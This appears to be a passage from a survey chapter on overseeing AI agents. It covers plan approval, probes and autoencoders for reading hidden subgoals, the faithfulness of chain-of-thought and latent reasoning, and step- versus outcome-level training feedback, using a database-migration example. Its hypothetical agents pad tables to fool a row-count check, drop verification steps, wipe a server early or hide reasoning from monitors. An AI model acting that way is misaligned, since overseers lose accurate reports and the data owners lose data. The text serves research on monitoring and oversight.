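A plan must allow for every state the job might start in, and every outcome that meets its stated goal must be acceptable. A reviewer can check both conditions. Suppose the goal of the database move is "the applications run on the new server". The applications might run even with two tables missing, so the agent could follow the plan and still lose data. The goal "every original table has an identical copy on the new server" would rule this out.

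Suppose the new server runs out of space at the seventeenth table. The agent could clear some temporary files and try again, load a smaller version from last month, or skip the table and continue with the plan. It could describe any of these as part of "load the tables". Clearing temporary files leaves the approved outcome unchanged. Loading last month's version gives the company old data, and skipping the table means the later wipe destroys data that was never copied to the new server. The person who approved the plan didn't agree to either of those outcomes.

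In Magentic-UI, every new plan goes back to the user for approval, but the agent decides whether a change needs a new plan. If it treats skipping a table as a detail of the current step, it won't ask. Asking about every change has drawbacks too. Three of the 12 participants found it excessive to have to approve a plan containing a change they had requested themselves. Replanning can also be frequent, as on a set of browser puzzles that clearly signal success, where the agent replanned in 52.9% of tasks.

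Felder and colleagues recommend that an agent ask for new approval when its plan's scope, assumptions or supporting evidence change. Under this rule, the agent could clear truly temporary files without asking, but would need approval to use old data or leave out a table. The rule works only if something other than the agent can detect the change. For example, a separate program could compare the tables on the two servers and block the wipe unless all 24 match, regardless of the agent's own assessment of its progress.

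### How closely agents keep to their plans

Agents also depart from plans they could have followed. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three open-weight models write plans and then act one step at a time. The models could see their plans, but nothing forced them to follow them. A run counted as faithful if the agent carried out, in order, all the planned steps that the researchers' software could check, even if it took other actions in between.

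The share of faithful runs ranged from 12% for one model on software bugs to 68% for another on web tasks. For plans of four or five steps, about the length of the plan for the database move, it ranged from 13% to 69%. For plans of more than ten steps, the share was never above 33%.

Some of this decline comes from plan length alone. An agent with an 85% chance of following each step will follow all of a five-step plan 44% of the time and all of a ten-step plan only 20% of the time. The test also treats every missed step as equally serious.

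Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, give partial credit instead. They combine the share of planned steps that the agent carried out, the share it first reached in the right order, and a term that falls when it adds unplanned kinds of step. The score is the cube root of the product of the three. Suppose the agent in the database move skips listing the tables and adds a restart of the new server. It scores

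∛(4/5 × 4/5 × 5/6) ≈ 0.81

If it carries out all five steps but wipes the old server before loading the new one, while customers are still using the old one, it scores

∛(1 × 4/5 × 1) ≈ 0.93

The far more dangerous run gets the higher score, so an overseer would need a measure that gives more weight to irreversible steps and to the checks that should come before them.

Liu and colleagues applied their measure to 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix software bugs. The plan, written by developers rather than the agents, was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Agents often followed habits from training instead of the prescribed order. Even when told to fix the bug before reproducing it, one model usually reproduced it first. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates for all four models. But agents sometimes solved a problem by skipping a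 step that had led them astray. The models in both studies were smaller or older than today's best, which may follow plans more closely.

Felder and colleagues used newer models and looked at which approved commitments the agents dropped. They had agents carry out all 32 plans the developers had accepted, then traced 51 specific requests the developers had added during review. The agents fulfilled 42 requests, 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with ordinary plan mode. Waypoint also instructed agents to record evidence for each test, which may explain much of the difference. The requests also differed between the two groups.

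In ordinary plan mode, agents dropped seven requests, six of which were for tests, a final verification or delivery in small stages. One developer had asked the agent to compare the finished work with every requirement, and the accepted plan included this, but the agent never did it. Every implementation passed the researchers' own tests, including one that had left out the planned web and mobile changes. If agents moving databases behave similarly, comparing the two databases is one of the steps they are most likely to drop.

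A program can enforce a plan's structure by controlling which step the agent works on. Oota and colleagues found that doing so raised success from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software bugs. The method that did best on the household tasks carries out several candidate plans and keeps the most promising result, which a company couldn't do on its only live database. Part of the gain on those tasks may also come from having more attempts.

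Enforcing the order of the steps would stop the agent from wiping the old server too early only if the approved plan had them in the right order. If the reviewer had accepted the six-line plan with the comparison at the end, the program would have made the agent wipe the old server before making the comparison.

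## Subgoals that exist only inside the network

A program can make an agent follow its plan in order, but the plan may not describe everything the agent is trying to achieve. If training rewarded the database agent whenever a final check of row counts passed, the network may choose commands to make the counts match, even though the step in its written plan is "load the tables". Both aims lead to the same commands until a table arrives damaged and the agent pads it with empty rows to match the count.

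Language models can settle on a later result without writing it down. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. They then examined the model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes its input. Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations already pointed to "rabbit" as the rhyme. When the researchers edited the activations to suggest a mouse instead, the ending changed about half the time.

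The rhyme is a very small subgoal. To find larger ones, an overseer needs access to the activations and a way to interpret them. A common tool is the *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts one property, such as the current subgoal, from the activations. To train it, researchers need examples for which they already know that property.

### Subgoals in a model that predicts actions

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) used two simulated worlds and defined the subgoals in both themselves. In one, an agent moves around a seven-by-seven grid and has to step on coloured cells in a given order. Each of its four subgoals is a particular pair of colours. In the other, a four-legged robot walks to coloured areas, and each colour is a subgoal. The robot's primitive actions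 are forces at its eight joints.

The researchers trained a sequence model, the kind of network behind language models, on recordings of expert agents performing these tasks. They trained it to predict the next action from the observations so far. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels showing which subgoal the expert was pursuing.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the grid-world model, using the true subgoals as labels. Probes on the early layers identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time, and probes from the middle of the network onwards about 50%, compared with about 25% for guessing. These scores are better than they sound, because several colours may lie in the same direction, and then nobody could tell from the first few moves which one the expert is heading for. The probes assigned the right subgoal a higher probability as the expert made more moves.

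But representing a subgoal isn't the same as pursuing it. This model was predicting someone else's behaviour, and a language model that reads a customer's complaint presumably represents the customer's goals too. To test whether the model could act on the subgoals, Kobayashi and colleagues built a controller for each one, a matrix U that changes the activations e at one layer:

e ← e + Ue

The researchers trained the controllers on labelled recordings and left the model unchanged. When they switched the controllers on in the right order, the model completed longer tasks that combined the subgoals in new ways. The controllers worked best in the middle layers of the network, although probes could read the subgoals in every layer from the middle to the last. An overseer might therefore find a subgoal in a layer where changing it has little effect.

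The next experiment removed the labels. A second network, the *metacontroller*, had to discover both the subgoals and the moments when they changed. At each step t it works as follows:

1. An encoder reads the activations from the whole recording, including the part still to come, and proposes a code z̃ₜ of eight numbers.
2. A switching gate βₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the proposal replaces the previous code.
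3. A decoder turns the resulting code zₜ into a controller for the sequence model.

The gate combines the codes by a weighted average:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

When βₜ is 0, the old code stays, and when it is 1, the new one replaces it. The metacontroller learns by improving the model's predictions of the expert's actions, with a penalty on how much information the codes carry. Although the training does not explicitly encourage rare switching, the gate stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped close to 1 when the expert turned to a new subgoal. In terms of the options framework, the gate acts as a termination condition, and the code selects the policy.

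### Learning to choose the codes

Kobayashi and colleagues used these codes as actions for a new agent, a method they call *internal reinforcement learning*. They froze the sequence model, the gate and the decoder. They replaced the encoder, which used information from the future, with a policy that uses only the past and picks a new code whenever the gate opens. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing a whole task and 0 otherwise.

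The grid-world task had six subgoals in a row, twice as many as any task in the recordings. An agent that sampled one move at a time from the sequence model succeeded about once in a million attempts. Standard reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from and failed to learn the task within a million episodes. Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both worlds. In the grid world, its policy has to make about six good choices instead of dozens.

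A version that chose a new code at every step also started with a fairly high success rate, but it didn't improve with training. Holding a code until the subgoal changes therefore seems to help the agent learn which choices earned the reward, as well as explore.

These environments are small and tidy, and the researchers say the size of the advantage needs testing elsewhere. They suggest trying the method on language models. If it works there, developers will have a reason to build agents whose high-level decisions consist of a few numbers, and a person who approves plans would have no plan to read.

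### When the match disappears

The gate matched the subgoals only because the researchers had frozen the sequence model first. When they trained it jointly with the metacontroller on the same objective, the match disappeared. For most settings of the information penalty, the gate opened only once, at the start of a run, so one code covered the whole task, much like the single option that runs throughout in some older methods.

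The jointly trained system still minimized its training objective, so a developer who checked only the objective would have seen nothing wrong. In the robot experiment, joint training produced codes that didn't line up with subgoals even though the sequence model started from its pretrained state. An overseer can't assume that an agent's internal switches mark changes of subgoal just because they did in another agent with the same design.

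Reinforcement learning over the jointly trained codes failed almost completely. This is somewhat reassuring, because the codes that people could interpret in these experiments were also the useful ones. But this may not hold for other agents, whose useful codes could divide a task in ways that no person would recognise.

Checking the match also required knowing the right answer, because Kobayashi and colleagues compared the gate's switches with the true subgoal changes by hand. They found that the metacontroller worked better when the recordings were closer to optimal. Records of real database moves contain false starts and detours, and nobody has marked where one subgoal ends and the next begins.

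### A subgoal without a name

A probe can report only the subgoals on its list. The grid-world probes give each subgoal g a score s(g) and convert the scores into probabilities:

P(g) = exp(s(g)) / Σₕ exp(s(h))

The sum runs over the named subgoals, so their probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a probe for the database agent has four labels: "back up", "load", "switch" and "wipe". The agent is trying to make the row counts match, which resembles loading. If "load" scores 2 and the other three score 0, the probe assigns "load" a probability of 71%, and the overseer sees a fairly confident answer that agrees with the plan.

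Adding a fifth label, "something else", helps only if the training data include examples of it, and there are no examples of a subgoal that nobody has thought of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the same limit in models trained to answer questions about activations, because researchers can train these models only on activations whose contents they can find out. *Activation Oracles* (2025) therefore tests such a model on information that is absent from the text it was given, which is closer to what an overseer needs.

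Software can supply some labels. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and took its labels from the agent's later actions. The probes predicted where the agent would move and which way it would push each box. The researchers compared these probes with baseline probes to check that they were reading a plan from the network and not computing one themselves. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) used a formal description of the planning problem to label which facts were true and which actions were valid.

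In the database move, software could label whether table 17 exists on both servers, or which command comes next. But someone still has to choose what to label, and they are unlikely to choose "the counts match but the data are garbled" unless they already suspect it.

### Reading without a list

An overseer can instead collect examples of what happens when a code is active, and name the code afterwards. Kobayashi and colleagues did this with the four-legged robot. They sampled codes at random, picked out runs in which the robot reached one colour and no other, and treated the code active in each run as an instruction to go to that colour. Then they switched these codes on partway through runs with new layouts. The robot reached the named colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. For a sequence of colours absent from the training data, success rose from 10% to 24%.

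The names are therefore informative, but an overseer who used them to predict the robot's behaviour would usually be wrong, partly because randomly sampled codes are noisy. The procedure also gives no name to a code that takes the robot somewhere other than a coloured area, so it still finds only the kinds of subgoal the researchers were looking for.

Switching a code on is an *intervention*, which tests whether the network uses what an overseer thinks they have found. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) intervened using probes, editing the network's activations and counting how often its moves changed as predicted. Interventions can rule out a wrong interpretation, but someone has to propose it first. On the company's servers, interventions would also require a test copy.

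The *natural language autoencoder* of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can propose interpretations that nobody has listed. It consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so it requires no labels. The trained autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

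In one case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers followed this up and found faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Similarly, if a description for the database agent kept mentioning row totals, a reviewer might be prompted to ask about them.

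However, a description is only a starting point for investigation. The describing model makes false claims about what the other model has read, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that these claims don't become rarer with training. The describing model also starts as a copy of the model it describes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the two therefore share assumptions, so a description may reflect what the describing model expects instead of what the other model computed. And as the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests, a description good enough to identify an activation may not explain it.

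Designers could avoid some of this translation by allowing an agent only subgoals that it can state. The part that chooses subgoals could pass only a sentence to the part that issues commands. That sentence would determine what the second part tries to do, as the goal vector does in Director. But if the two parts were trained together, they might come to use ordinary words in ways that people don't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this risk because nothing in their main objective keeps the descriptions readable. They first trained both models on ordinary summaries and added a penalty to keep the language from drifting.

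### How much written reasoning reveals

Many language models already write out their reasoning before they answer or act, a practice called *chain of thought*. An overseer of the database move could use this text to fill in much of what the five-line plan leaves out, such as why the agent chose to skip a table. How useful the text is depends on whether the model's behaviour follows from it.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by putting a hint in a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model uses it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models disclosed the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 evaluation of 12 open-weight models, whose faithfulness depended more on training method than on size. Their scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%,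 so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured when a model settles on its answer. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the model's activations partway through its reasoning. A second language model read the reasoning text so far and judged whether it had reached an answer. On easy questions, which mostly test recall, the probes were accurate almost from the start, while the second model needed much more of the text. On these questions, the first model was still writing what looked like deliberation after it had effectively settled on an answer.

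On hard science questions, the probe and the reader improved more nearly together. The researchers compared how fast each one's accuracy rose as the text went on:

| Model | Gap on easy questions | Gap on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A gap near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the activations did. DeepSeek-R1 came close to that on hard questions, but GPT-OSS did not. These results fit earlier findings, reported in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task.

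If the pattern carries over to agents, written reasoning should reveal most about the difficult parts of a job, such as recovering from a failed load. It may reveal little about routine commands, including the command to wipe a server. Multiple-choice answers are also a rough stand-in for subgoals, because an agent may pursue a subgoal over hundreds of steps and has to record much of what it needs to remember in its text or in files.

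An agent's written reasoning can be accurate and still leave out what an overseer needs. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that distinguishes *faithfulness* from *monitorability*, which a model lacks if it omits key factors. The database agent might correctly explain how it loads each table without mentioning that it will treat matching row counts as success. One test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the behaviour changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several versions, including inserting mistakes and replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. These tests can show that the agent ignores what it wrote, but they don't reveal what it left out.

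### Reasoning without words

Written reasoning is slow and takes a lot of compute, so some researchers are replacing it with *latent reasoning*, in which the model feeds its final activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a word at each step. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that training doesn't directly supervise these vectors, so nothing requires them to represent a step that a person would recognise.

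Latent reasoning does save tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), but so far the models are small. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) compared versions of a one-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic. With written reasoning, the model got 59.4% right using about 30 tokens, while with a latent method called CODI it got 56.0% using about 13.

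They then converted the vector at each latent step into the words and numbers it most resembled, and looked for known solutions among them. When the models answered correctly, a full solution appeared in 65% to 93% of cases if numbers from the question also counted. Solutions to unrelated problems appeared in at most 8% of cases.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also had a method that needs no known solution. The method is to guess which calculation a vector contains, change a number in the question, and check whether the decoded result changes as it should if the guess is right. For the most readable model, this recovered a line of reasoning for 93% of correct answers if one of three such checks had to succeed at each step, and for 67% if all three did. The recovery rate was far lower for wrong answers, by as much as 62 percentage points. The method therefore works least well when the model is making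 a mistake, which is when overseers most need to read its reasoning.

Arithmetic also suits the method because software can try every combination of a few numbers and operations, whereas there is no complete list of the aims an agent might have while moving a database. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that these models learned from worked solutions, which may be why people could interpret them. Models that learned latent reasoning in some other way might be much harder to interpret.

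Even a readable pattern may play no part in producing the answer. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a comparison model that used learned placeholder tokens instead of feeding its activations back in. Correct intermediate results appeared more often in this model than in CODI, which does feed its activations back in, so finding such results can't prove that a model is reasoning in the proposed way.

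Removing the latent steps is a stronger test, but it can mislead too. In *CALR* (2026), removing or randomizing them cut one system's accuracy from 43% to 1%, which suggests that they were an essential part of its reasoning. But replacing them with the steps from a different problem left accuracy at 42%. The system needed vectors of the right kind in those positions, but it didn't use any information in them about the specific problem.

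In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether training latent steps to be describable makes a model easier to monitor. They compared CODI, which has no such training, with SIM-CoT, in which a decoder learns to turn each latent step back into the written step it replaced. They planted hints in questions and tried to detect when a model had relied on one. SIM-CoT was no easier to monitor than CODI, and on commonsense questions its decoder produced the same uninformative phrase about "people" every time. This is only one attempt on a one-billion-parameter model, but it shows that a designer can add a description channel and still get uninformative descriptions.

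Probes on the activations behind the answer did best in most of the tests, whether the model reasoned in words or in vectors. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning isn't necessarily harder to monitor. But they could train those probes only because they had planted the hints and so could label each case. On a new set of commonsense questions, the probe for SIM-CoT scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

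Skills can also take this form. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions*, had language models attempt the same problems many times, then averaged the activations of good and bad attempts separately at the same point. The difference between the two averages is a vector that pushes a failing attempt towards success. Their system stores these vectors. When the model reaches a similar state, the system tries a vector for a few tokens and applies it if the model becomes more confident. Average accuracy rose by 1.9% to 7.5%, and the models wrote up to 35% fewer tokens.

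A person could test such a vector as they would any other skill, but they couldn't read it first. The library favours attempts that are correct and short, so it could come to hold a vector with the same effect as the written lesson "skip verification to save time". A reviewer could find and delete the written lesson, but wouldn't recognise the vector.

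## Training feedback on steps, subtasks or whole runs

An agent's plans, skills and internal subgoals depend partly on its training, so people can influence them before the agent works on a real server. They have to choose whether to score only the final result (outcome supervision) or the intermediate steps (process supervision).

### One run scored two ways

Suppose the company lets the agent practise the database move on simulated servers. In one attempt, the agent turns off error checking so that the tables load faster. No errors happen to occur, and the run ends with all 24 tables intact and the applications working.

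A common form of outcome supervision compares several attempts at the same task. Each run gets an *advantage*, and every step in the run receives it as credit:

A = (R − mean reward of the attempts) / (standard deviation of those rewards)

If two of four attempts succeed (R = 1) and two fail (R = 0), the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Every step of a successful run then receives +1, and every step of a failed run receives −1. A reviewer who scored the successful run step by step would object to turning off error checking and wiping the old server before anyone had compared the copies.

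| Step | Credit under outcome supervision | Credit under process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| List the tables | +1 | +1 |
| Back up the tables | +1 | +1 |
| Turn off error checking | +1 | −1 |
| Load the tables | +1 | +1 |
| Point the applications at the new server | +1 | +1 |
| Wipe the old server | +1 | −1 |

In one of the failed attempts, the agent left error checking on and ran out of disk space. Every step in that attempt receives −1, including the decision to leave error checking on. With enough attempts, outcome supervision can correct this penalty, because some runs without error checking will fail. But if loading rarely goes wrong in the simulation, the agent mostly learns that skipping the check is faster.

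An agent also learns nothing from outcome supervision when all its attempts at a task fail, because every reward then equals the mean. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *TRCA* that this is common early in training. When a small language model attempted several long tasks, 96.5% of its runs failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts at the same task contained no success. Yet human annotators and a language model found useful signals in 72.2% of the actions in failed runs. That figure is generous because it includes actions that were merely valid, but it suggests that a single final score discards a lot of information.

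Process supervision keeps that information, but someone has to provide it. A thousand practice runs of 240 commands each would need 240,000 judgements.

### The early results in mathematics

Researchers first compared the two kinds of feedback on mathematics problems, where a solution divides naturally into lines. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used school-level problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Feedback on final answers produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, and needed fewer labels. But correct reasoning required feedback on steps, or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback. Their best results lowered the share of wrong final answers to 12.7%, from a previous best of 16.8%. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

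Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder competition problems and about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. They trained one reward model on those judgements and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of many solutions to the same problem. The model trained on step judgements picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers and 70% for a majority vote.

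OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), a summary of this work, described the result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. It added that nobody knew how far the result would generalize beyond mathematics. The main comparison tested how well reward models choose among finished solutions, and did not use their scores to train the model that writes the solutions.

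Since then, training has moved towards feedback on outcomes. *GEAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes outcome-based reinforcement learning as a standard approach for improving language-model agents. Researchers still use feedback on steps, but it now often comes from software instead of people. The tasks have also changed, and an agent's mistakes, such as sending an email or deleting a file, may be harder to undo than a bad line in a mathematical solution.

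### Ought's case for supervising the process

In a 2022 essay, Ought, a research organisation, argued more broadly for systems built on task decompositions that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps. Ought wanted people to have the same basis for trusting AI systems that engineers had for trusting the James Webb Space Telescope. The engineers had never watched a similar telescope succeed, but they expected this one to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

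It gave two main reasons. First, some important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, produce no outcome in time to learn from. Second, where an outcome can be measured, a sufficiently capable system may find it easier to manipulate the measurement than to do the work. Each component has less reason to manipulate the final score if it does a job that people understand and is trained only to do that job well.

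Ivan Vendrov, replying to the essay, doubted that process-based systems stay easier to understand as they grow. He thought that if he knew what outcome a system had been optimized for, and in what environment, he could probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. Both kinds of system can fail on inputs chosen to break them, but software can probably find such inputs more easily for the learned system. He concluded that people might do better to use their limited supervision to specify the outcome.

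Vendrov's advice is attractive for the database move. The company could spend a day writing a final check that compares every table, tests the applications and looks for damage elsewhere, and software could run it after each of thousands of practice attempts. But the check covers only what its writers think of, and a reckless run that happens to go well still passes. His reply also does not address Ought's first reason, because nobody can specify a useful training outcome for a forecast that takes thirty years to test. The choice therefore depends a good deal on whether someone can check the task's result soon and thoroughly.

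### When the agent writes the decomposition

Ought did not require a person to divide up the task. The system could do so as it worked, since "task decomposition is another subtask, after all". Someone then has to supervise the decomposition as well as the subtasks. The engineers knew why the telescope's modules would add up to a working telescope, but a person who scores an agent's steps one at a time may approve all of them without noticing that one is missing. The table above has no row for comparing the two databases, so a reviewer can only penalize the omission at a later step. Reviewing the whole list might help, but in the experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted flawed plans as readily as good ones.

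The meaning of the parts can also change during training. Ought warned that if designers start with a sensible decomposition and then optimize everything for one overall score, the components soon stop making sense on their own. Its example was MuZero, a game-playing system with a component that looks like a model of the world. Because all the components were trained together, this one need not represent anything a person would recognise. Similarly, an agent's subgoal "load the tables" could come to mean "make the row counts match". Agents that invent their own subgoals are more vulnerable to this change because they have no human definition of each part to return to.

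Ought suggested that part of the system could reject changes that blur the components' roles. One reader asked why operators would keep such a rule under pressure to improve the overall result. The reader thought modular systems were more likely to win on cost, because developers can reuse a general-purpose component in many products. Reuse would preserve the boundaries between components, but it wouldn't help with subgoals that an agent invents for a single job.

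Part of Ought's argument still holds if the only reward comes from people judging each step in advance. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* notes that this approach is now also called MONA. But most recent training methods for agents still base part of the reward on the final result.

### Preferences over runs, steps and groups of actions

Most experiments on these methods measure which unit of feedback helps an agent learn most from limited data. They rarely test whether a person could judge that unit correctly.

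Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, compared units of three sizes. Their method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), trains on pairs of behaviours, one better than the other. For each pair it reduces the loss

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the better behaviour and l is the worse one. π is the probability of each behaviour under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of w relative to l.

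HPL applies this formula at three levels. The better behaviour always comes from a successful run by GPT-4o, a stronger model, and the worse from attempts by the model being trained.

- For whole runs, it compares a complete GPT-4o run with a less successful one.
- For single steps, it starts partway through a GPT-4o run and compares the rest of that run with the model's own alternative. The pair shows the effect of a decision at one step, although it includes everything that follows.
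- For groups, it compares a few consecutive actions by GPT-4o with the same number of actions by the model from the same point.

Comparing whole runs gives a stable signal but doesn't show which part of a long run affected the outcome. Comparing steps assigns credit more precisely, but it requires estimating how good each step was. A common method is to have the model finish the task several times from that step onward and count the successes. Gao and colleagues used five completions to score each group of steps.

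Five completions per action are too few to reliably tell similar actions apart. If one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 50%, the better one scores higher only about half the time, the worse one scores higher about a quarter of the time, and the rest are ties. A group of several actions can make a bigger difference to the result. If two groups lead to success 90% and 30% of the time, five completions each rank them correctly 97% of the time. There are also fewer groups than steps, so the same total number of completions allows more for each group.

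Gao and colleagues also offer a proof that grouping actions greatly reduces noise at the expense of a small error, but it explains little about their experiments. The error comes from ignoring what happens after a group of k actions, and they bound it by γᵏ · 2R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. Their tasks give one reward at the end, with γ close to 1. With γ at 0.99 and groups of three actions, the bound is about 194 times the largest possible reward, which is too large to rule out any error that could occur in these tasks.

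The experiments covered simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and database queries (InterCode-SQL). The first three columns of scores are success rates for a model with 7 billion parameters. The averages combine those three scores with three others.

| Unit of feedback | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop | InterCode-SQL | Average, 7B model | Average, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
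| None (imitation only) | 73.6 | 31.8 | 65.2 | 60.9 | 52.0 |
| Whole runs | 77.9 | 33.2 | 67.0 | 63.5 | 55.4 |
| Single steps | 78.1 | 33.7 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 55.5 |
| HPL, three equal groups per run | 78.9 | 34.3 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
| HPL, groups of three actions | 78.6 | 33.8 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 56.7 |
| HPL, cut where the model is uncertain | 83.3 | 35.3 | 67.8 | 66.9 | 57.0 |
| HPL, cut by apparent goal | 84.1 | 35.2 | 68.5 | 67.3 | 59.4 |

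Feedback on whole runs and feedback on single steps worked about equally well. All four versions of HPL did better than either on average. In the best version, GPT-4o read each run and divided it by apparent goal, such as finding an object or using an appliance. For the 7B model, its lead over the version that divided runs at points of uncertainty was smaller than the variation between training runs. The version that divided each run into three equal groups was the worst of the four for the larger model and the second best for the smaller one.

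One ALFWorld task was to put a cool mug in a cabinet. The agent trained on single steps put a mug away without cooling it and treated the task as finished. The HPL agent took the mug to the fridge first.

Removing any one of the three levels of comparison lowered the 7B model's scores, and removing groups lowered them most on every benchmark. But HPL also presents the group comparisons in order, starting with short groups and obvious differences, so removing the groups removes this ordering too. When Gao and colleagues kept the groups but dropped the ordering, the 7B model's average fell by 2.5 points to 65.3, about 1.5 points above the average for training on single steps alone. Much of HPL's advantage may therefore come from the order of the examples.

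Groups also took fewer model calls to score than single steps did, about 200,000 compared with about 750,000 on ALFWorld. But HPL uses both kinds of data, so the complete method still needs the single-step calls.

### Feedback on the subgoal and on its execution

HPL cuts up finished runs. When an agent states its own subgoals as it works, training can instead score the choice of a subgoal separately from the attempt to reach it. In Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), *HIPIF*, the agent names a subgoal, acts until it judges that the subgoal is complete, and then names the next one. Simple rules penalize it for clear mistakes:

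- A subgoal loses points if it refers to an object that isn't there. In a successful run, it also loses points if its last action had no effect.
- Execution loses points if the agent repeats an action under the same subgoal and gets the same response. Badly formatted output also costs points.

Each step's score is the final result of the run plus any penalties. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method succeeded on 96.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.3% without the penalties. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, it succeeded on 64.8% with the penalties and 57.0% without them. Diao and colleagues removed all the penalties together, so these results don't show whether feedback on subgoals mattered more than feedback on execution.

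This separation would help a human reviewer too, because a failed load and a foolish decision to load need different corrections. But the rules detect only obvious errors. "Wipe the old server" would pass even if the agent had not yet copied the tables, because it refers to a real server and has an effect.

After finishing a subgoal, the agent also shortens its history to the subgoal's name and the last response, which saves text and helps it keep track. In the database move, the shortened history might contain only "back up the tables" and the faulty skill's "done", so neither the agent nor someone reading it would see that two copies were missing.

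### Units that fit the learning signal

Li and colleagues let the unit vary in size. Their method runs the same model twice over each attempt, once normally and once given the correct answer. A new segment begins where the two predictions for the next token differ sharply. It lasts until the model becomes much less certain about the next token, and every token in it receives the same weight. These segments get less of the credit in a successful attempt and more of the blame in a failed one.

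On mathematics problems where the model could use a programming tool, feedback on the best-performing segments raised accuracy to 73.9%, from 67.6% with ordinary outcome supervision. These segments often began at words such as "so" or "but", where a reviewer would be unlikely to start. Dividing the runs at each tool call, the unit that a permission prompt shows to a person, gave 68.2%, slightly below the other alternatives tested.

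Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had more success with boundaries that people would recognise. They treat everything the agent writes before the environment responds as one turn, for example a search query with the reasoning before it. A network that estimates the chance of eventual success changed its estimates mostly between turns and much less within them. The method therefore sets credit for each turn and then adjusts it for each token:

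token credit = turn credit + β · (local estimate − average local estimate in the turn)

The adjustments cancel out within each turn, so the turn's average credit stays the same. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult web searches, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 48.1% of questions correctly on the first try, compared with 43.8% for the best competing method. With β set to 0, so that every token in a turn received equal credit, the model scored 41.8%.

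The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues divided runs at tool calls and let the first token set the weight for everything up to the next call, which is a crude way to score a long stretch. Ren and colleagues estimated each turn's value from the situations before and after it, and their tasks involved many more exchanges with the environment. How well a unit works depends on the signal attached to it, so neither study identifies a best size for agents in general.

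### Who can judge a step

In these four methods, the judgements used in training came from GPT-4o's successful runs, simple rules, known correct answers and final results, not from people scoring steps. Any weakness in the final check can therefore affect the credit given to every step and subtask.

Suppose turning off error checking damages a table in one load out of twenty. If software scores that decision by letting the agent finish the job five times, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that no run causes damage and the decision looks harmless. An administrator reading the step would object to it. But the administrator couldn't usefully judge a segment that runs from "so" to the next uncertain word, even if that segment were ideal for training.

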